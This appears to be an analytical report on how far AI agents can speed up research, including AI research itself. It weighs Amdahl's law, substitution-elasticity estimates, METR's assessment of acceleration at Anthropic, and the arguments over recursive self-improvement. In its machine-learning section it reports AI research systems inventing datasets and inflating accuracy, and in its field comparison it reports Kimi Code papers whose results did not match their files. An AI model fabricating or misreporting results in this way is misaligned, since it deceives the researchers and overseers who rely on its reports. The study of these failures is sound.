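| Interpretability | GPU | 5.06 | 4.22 |
| Compiler optimisation | CPU | 4.47 | 4.00 |
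| Natural language processing | GPU | 4.99 | 4.00 |
| Generative models | GPU | 4.79 | 3.85 |
| Supervised representation learning | GPU | 4.56 | 3.85 |
| Privacy in machine learning | GPU | 4.93 | 3.70 |

The ranking depends heavily on whether reviewers could see the code. Papers on datasets and benchmarks ranked first by a wide margin when reviewers saw only the manuscript, but fell to the middle once reviewers checked the experiments. Zhang and colleagues think that agents write more polished papers in well-established GPU fields such as vision and language, but that experiments there are harder to run correctly.

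Averaged over fields, CPU papers scored 4.33 with code and logs, and GPU papers scored 4.06. In 40% of CPU papers and 56% of GPU papers, there were too few experiments to support the conclusions. This is consistent with the idea that simple experiments that need little compute help, but the differences between individual fields are too small to mean much. Privacy came last mainly because one Kimi paper scored zero. Without that paper, the field's average would rise from 3.70 to about 4.17.

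To test whether computing power limited the agents, Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPU projects on faster processors. The average score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26, and they concluded that the agents' weakness was experiment design. But they repeated the projects only with Codex, which had done almost equally well in CPU and GPU fields. Kimi, which had the largest gap between the two, might have gained more.

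The choice of agent mattered about as much as the field. Scored with code and logs, Claude Code's papers averaged 4.60, Codex's 4.51 and Kimi Code's 3.38. The reported results or methods did not match the files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. Codex's reporting was more accurate partly because it attempted less, and it described many of its papers as pilot studies. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

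The agents wrote all their experiments in Python and shell scripts, even for operating system design, where researchers normally use C or C++. Several papers in that field studied simulated operating systems. A field can therefore look easy to automate because the agent has replaced the field's usual experiments with simpler ones.

All 13 fields belong to computer science, and even the biology papers relied on existing data. The comparison includes no field with an equivalent of Lean and none in which a trial takes months, so it covers only a narrow part of the range between mathematics and medicine. The agents also used models from early 2026.

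### Machine learning with and without a score

Machine learning experiments run on a computer and can use public code and standard datasets, and many are small enough for a single graphics processor. When the goal is to raise a score, the result can be evaluated by measuring the model's errors on data not used in training.

That evaluator is trustworthy only if the agent cannot change the data or choose which results to report. Undark describes a study in which Nihar Shah and colleagues added noise to a dataset so that very high accuracy was impossible. The AI Scientist-v2 still reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. It and another system, Agent Laboratory, seem to have sometimes invented a dataset and presented the results as if they came from the original. An agent cannot tamper in this way with a proof checker that runs separately from it, or with a division that anyone can repeat.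 In machine learning, someone has to lock the evaluation before the agent starts work.

Some tasks that developers call open-ended still have a score. In a task that *AutoResearch* (2026) calls open-ended method exploration, a system devised its own way to improve searches that match images with text. The system could check its method against a standard measure of search quality, which rose from 32.84 to 34.69. Devising a method is harder than tuning settings but easier than deciding what to measure.

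Published papers contain many such decisions. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' choices with those in 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks, its highest category. Across 456 attempts at different stages of research, the agents often failed to arrive at the papers' key decisions. A different decision can be just as good, so this measures similarity, not quality. Still, frequent misses on such highly rated papers suggest that agents do not yet readily make such choices.

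Machine learning is useful for judging the four criteria because it includes tasks with and without an evaluator. An agent raising a score and an agent exploring an open question can use the same computers, datasets and code, and each trial can take the same time. The main difference is that the open question has no evaluator, and agents do much worse on it. Open questions also tend to involve longer projects and vaguer instructions, so the missing evaluator may not explain the whole gap. Still, fast experiments and plentiful code were not enough to make up for the lack of an evaluator.

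## How much automation can speed up discovery

Agents can do much of the engineering in a machine learning project faster than people can, but they make little progress on open-ended questions and cannot speed up experiments on living cells. The speedup of a whole project can be estimated with Amdahl's law, a standard engineering formula, and depends on the share of the work that agents do faster.

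### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a project used to take one year. AI automates work that filled a share *f* of that year, and does it *s* times faster than people. The automated work now takes *f*/*s* of a year, while the rest still takes 1 − *f*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

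speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

| Share of work automated | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

An agent that does half the work a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about twice as fast, and speeding up the agent further would hardly help. Automating a larger share of the work helps much more. If the agent does 80% of the work at the same speed, the work left to people takes up 96% of the shortened project.

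The work that remains in automated research includes choosing a question, deciding what would count as an answer, preparing a sound evaluator, waiting for experiments and finding errors in programs that ran normally. In the trial by Beel and colleagues, a system that wrote its own template would have cut the human work from 25 hours to 10, a 2.5-fold speedup, but better template writing could not have reduced it further.

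In laboratory science, a larger share of the work remains after automation. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, notes that Robin and Co-Scientist did reading and hypothesis work in hours that would usually take a team weeks or months. If that work fills two months of a three-year project, doing it instantly makes the project only 6% faster.

The formula can underestimate the speedup because it treats the remaining work as fixed. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London took most of a decade to work out how the genetic elements in the Co-Scientist test spread between bacteria. According to Google DeepMind, the system ranked the same explanation first of five within two days, and having it at the start would have saved the team years. The team would still have needed experiments to confirm the explanation, but could have skipped some of the experiments that tested wrong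 ideas.

An estimate of the speedup can also be too optimistic, because automation creates new work. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing so much of the code. Suppose AI does 95% of a project's work a hundred times faster than people would. The whole project then goes 16.8 times faster, but only 6.3 times faster if people must spend a tenth of its original time on extra checking.

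### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

The Co-Scientist example raises a question that Amdahl's law leaves out, which is how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Let *L* be research labour, meaning the thinking done by people or AI, and let *K* be the computing power available for experiments. A common choice, which gives the two inputs equal weight here, is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

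output = (½*K*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use about *σ*% more computing per worker.

When *σ* is 0.5, *r* is −1. With computing power fixed at 1, the formula becomes 1 / (½ + ½/*L*), which is Amdahl's law with half the work automated. Unlimited labour can then at most double output. The table shows the effect of increasing only labour at other elasticities.

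| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits output. The economist Charles Jones compares the tasks that hold back production in this way to the weak links in a chain, since strengthening the other links does little good. But the limit can be far off. At an elasticity of 0.8, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output to only a third of its limit, so a laboratory could speed up for years before a shortage of computing power held it back.

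Computing power for experiments is one of several possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers data, computing power for training the final model, and human labour. If AI can help with only some parts of research and the number of people stays the same, each additional copy of the AI brings a smaller gain.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, mostly before AI did much of the research itself. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should have bought much more computing per employee.

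When Whitfill and Wu measured computing in raw operations, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no ceiling. When they instead measured it by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

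The data are not enough to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures on computing used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption, which keeps the number of large experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated computing prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just under the level where a ceiling appears.

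How much automation can speed up discovery depends heavily on whether small experiments predict results in large models. If they do, a company can test many ideas with little compute. The changes that Karpathy's agents found on a small model also worked on a larger one, which is encouraging, but they came from a single program. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress depends on algorithms whose advantage appears only at a new scale, which small experiments would miss.

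#### The conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu also asked when automated AI research would speed itself up without limit. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, *Q*, improves at this rate:

rate of improvement = *c* · *Q*ᵃ · *F*ᵇ

Here *F* is research effort (the output of the CES function) and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent *b* is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

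Now suppose AI can fully replace human researchers, but the company's computers stay the same. Better algorithms let the company run more copies of the AI, so labour grows with *Q*. The growth rate keeps rising if the elasticity and *a* + *b* are both greater than 1. Earlier research on other technologies suggests this is possible, though the evidence is mixed.

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power limits how large *F* can get, and growth becomes explosive only if *a* is greater than 1. In that case, each discovery would make the next so much easier that even a constant team of human researchers would produce explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

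### What scientists report

In science as a whole, the reported gains are modest. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. At that rate, 40 hours of work would take about 33, a speedup of about 1.2 times. The savings are self-reported, and Google has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI tools to scientists.

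About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking, as Amdahl's law predicts when AI speeds up the early stages. A longer backlog can still be useful if it lets scientists test better ideas first, but the survey did not establish whether they do.

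A much larger study suggests that counting papers would overstate the gain. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify research that involved AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

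Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a collective move towards areas with plenty of data. That fits what is seen with automated scientists, which also depend on existing material. However, the drop in range is small, and the study covers several generations of AI, most of them much simpler than today's agents. Productive scientists may also adopt new tools sooner, so AI did not necessarily cause the threefold difference in output.

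One widely cited study of AI and discovery no longer counts as evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, posted a paper on the effects of AI at a materials laboratory. MIT later reviewed the paper and said it had "no confidence" in the reliability or validity of the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

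### The measured speedup at Anthropic

Agents should bring the largest gains at AI companies, because the experiments run on computers and the staff have the newest models. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

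The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed the figure's uncertainty.

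The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Agents are best at these tasks, so the index could exaggerate improvement in harder work.

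Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. Anthropic, which had invited METR in, had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

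#### Why individual gains look so much larger

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains for themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Months earlier, METR (2026) had criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

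Even if the employees were right, a company would not speed up as much as its staff, because people also wait for experiments and for each other. By Anthropic's own count, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If Claude had done its 26% instantly and left the rest unchanged, the work would have gone at most 1.35 times as fast. A doubling therefore means that AI also sped up the work that people led. This calculation is rough because the figures describe the company's present work, not how long each task would have taken before.

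The employees' figure also matters for the substitution model. Suppose labour and computing have equal weight, computing keeps growing at its old pace, and progress is proportional to research effort. If AI multiplied labour by 12, an elasticity of 0.5 would produce a speedup of 1.85, which is almost what METR measured. Anthropic would then be close to its ceiling of 2. If AI only tripled labour, the elasticity would have to be about 2 to give the same speedup, and there would be no ceiling. The measured doubling could therefore be near the end of the acceleration or early in it.

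Davidson concludes more cautiously from the report that the strictest bottleneck theories must be wrong, since more labour has already roughly doubled the pace. Computing power could still become a constraint later, on this view. The calculation above supports this conclusion. With equal weights, a speedup of 1.9 requires an elasticity of at least 0.48. A speedup of 1.4 requires only 0.33, so even this limited conclusion depends on which of METR's figures is right.

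### The case for compounding progress

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that agents are good at this kind of work. Major new ideas like the transformer arrive years apart. If that is right, the tendency of automated research to stay close to known methods matters less, because many small improvements can still produce a much better model, which then speeds up the next round of improvements.

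The essay supports this with a test that Anthropic repeats for each new model. The model receives a program that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not represent the speedup of a real training run.

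In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

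Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if AI never learned to choose good problems, because people could spend nearly all their time on direction and each person could steer many more projects. It estimates that direction makes up less than a tenth of the work. If the share is 5%, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to twentyfold, and reaching that limit would require agents to do the other 95%, including the experiments, almost instantly.

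The bolder prediction is that AI will learn research judgement as well. To test this, Anthropic collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models to suggest the next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model of November 2025 had scored 51%.

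These moments were all chosen because the person had done badly. On 127 other occasions, when the person's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is meaningful because they faced the same situations, but the 64% figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A fair comparison would need moments picked at random.

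*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these trends, in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.

Davidson separates the date of full automation from what happens afterwards. For progress to keep accelerating on the same computers, more capable models must provide more research labour, the extra labour must add to total research effort, and the extra effort must produce still more capable models. A weak step in this loop can stop the acceleration. After METR's report, Davidson was much more confident about early automation but only moderately more confident about an intelligence explosion. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation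 to make AI progress two to three times faster.

### The case for bottlenecks

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents will bring rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as making existing AI systems cheaper and faster. They doubt this will lead to broad self-improvement, because much of AI research has no score to optimize. In their shadow evaluations, agents did all the engineering but could not answer the research questions.

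They expect further bottlenecks even if agents overcome this weakness. Computing power may run short, and some research needs data from real-world experiments. There may also be constraints that nobody has noticed because something else is holding progress back. Few people worried about the energy supply of data centres before companies began to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them. The importance of good practice environments for reinforcement learning was also unclear until developers found a use for them.

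The argument about unseen bottlenecks is hard to test, because any fast progress is compatible with an obstacle further ahead. But METR's experience gives it some support. METR found no significant limits on algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but said its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in its conclusion.

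Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also questions the benchmarks behind the forecasts, comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI completed successfully 80% of the time at OpenAI grew from June to October 2026, but far more slowly than popular forecasts had predicted. Naam suggests that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the answers, while real work is messier. These figures come from different companies than METR's, so they do not contradict the finding about Anthropic, but they are a good reason not to assume that its benchmark gains apply to research in general.

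### Algorithms and computing power

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 give some support to both sides. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish stressed, however, that computing power remains an important basis for AI research and development.

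The two statements are compatible because a cheap final training run can follow a lot of expensive research. A better algorithm gets more out of a given training run, but to find one, a company may have to try hundreds of ideas that fail, and every trial uses computing power.

McCandlish thinks that as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, progress could accelerate even without much larger training runs. This is possible if AI can learn enough from the experiments that existing computers can run. If it needs many more experiments, or larger ones, computing power will still limit progress, even if the final training runs need little of it.

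McCandlish also warned that training compute reflects the pace of progress less accurately than outsiders expect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses another measure, the loss after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. This loss does not reflect what models gain from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches them skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

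### The disputed assumption

Kapoor and Narayanan and Anthropic both cite Amdahl's law, but they disagree about the share of research that AI cannot yet do. Kapoor and Narayanan think much of it may be hard to automate, so speeding up the rest would soon stop helping. Anthropic expects this share to shrink as models improve, perhaps until people are no longer needed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quantifies this assumption. In its model, research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology makes AI more efficient at the tasks it already does and reduces the share that only people can do. If that share stays at 20%, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to fivefold, however efficient AI becomes. If each new generation of AI models halves the share, the limit rises to tenfold and then twentyfold. The paper's model leaves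 out limits on computing power, so even a rapidly shrinking human share would not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

Rapid compounding therefore requires that skill at the tasks agents can practise carries over to choosing questions and judging results, and that the extra research succeeds without a matching increase in experiments. Past gains in coding do not establish either condition. Anthropic's test of next steps is an early attempt to measure the first, though with Claude as its own judge. The most useful evidence on the second would be a measure of how much more AI companies discover when they add research labour but no computing power. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised experiments on this.

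The disagreement is mostly about AI research. In medicine, even Anthropic expects the slow steps to limit the speed of discovery, because no amount of intelligence can reveal today what a drug does after decades of use.
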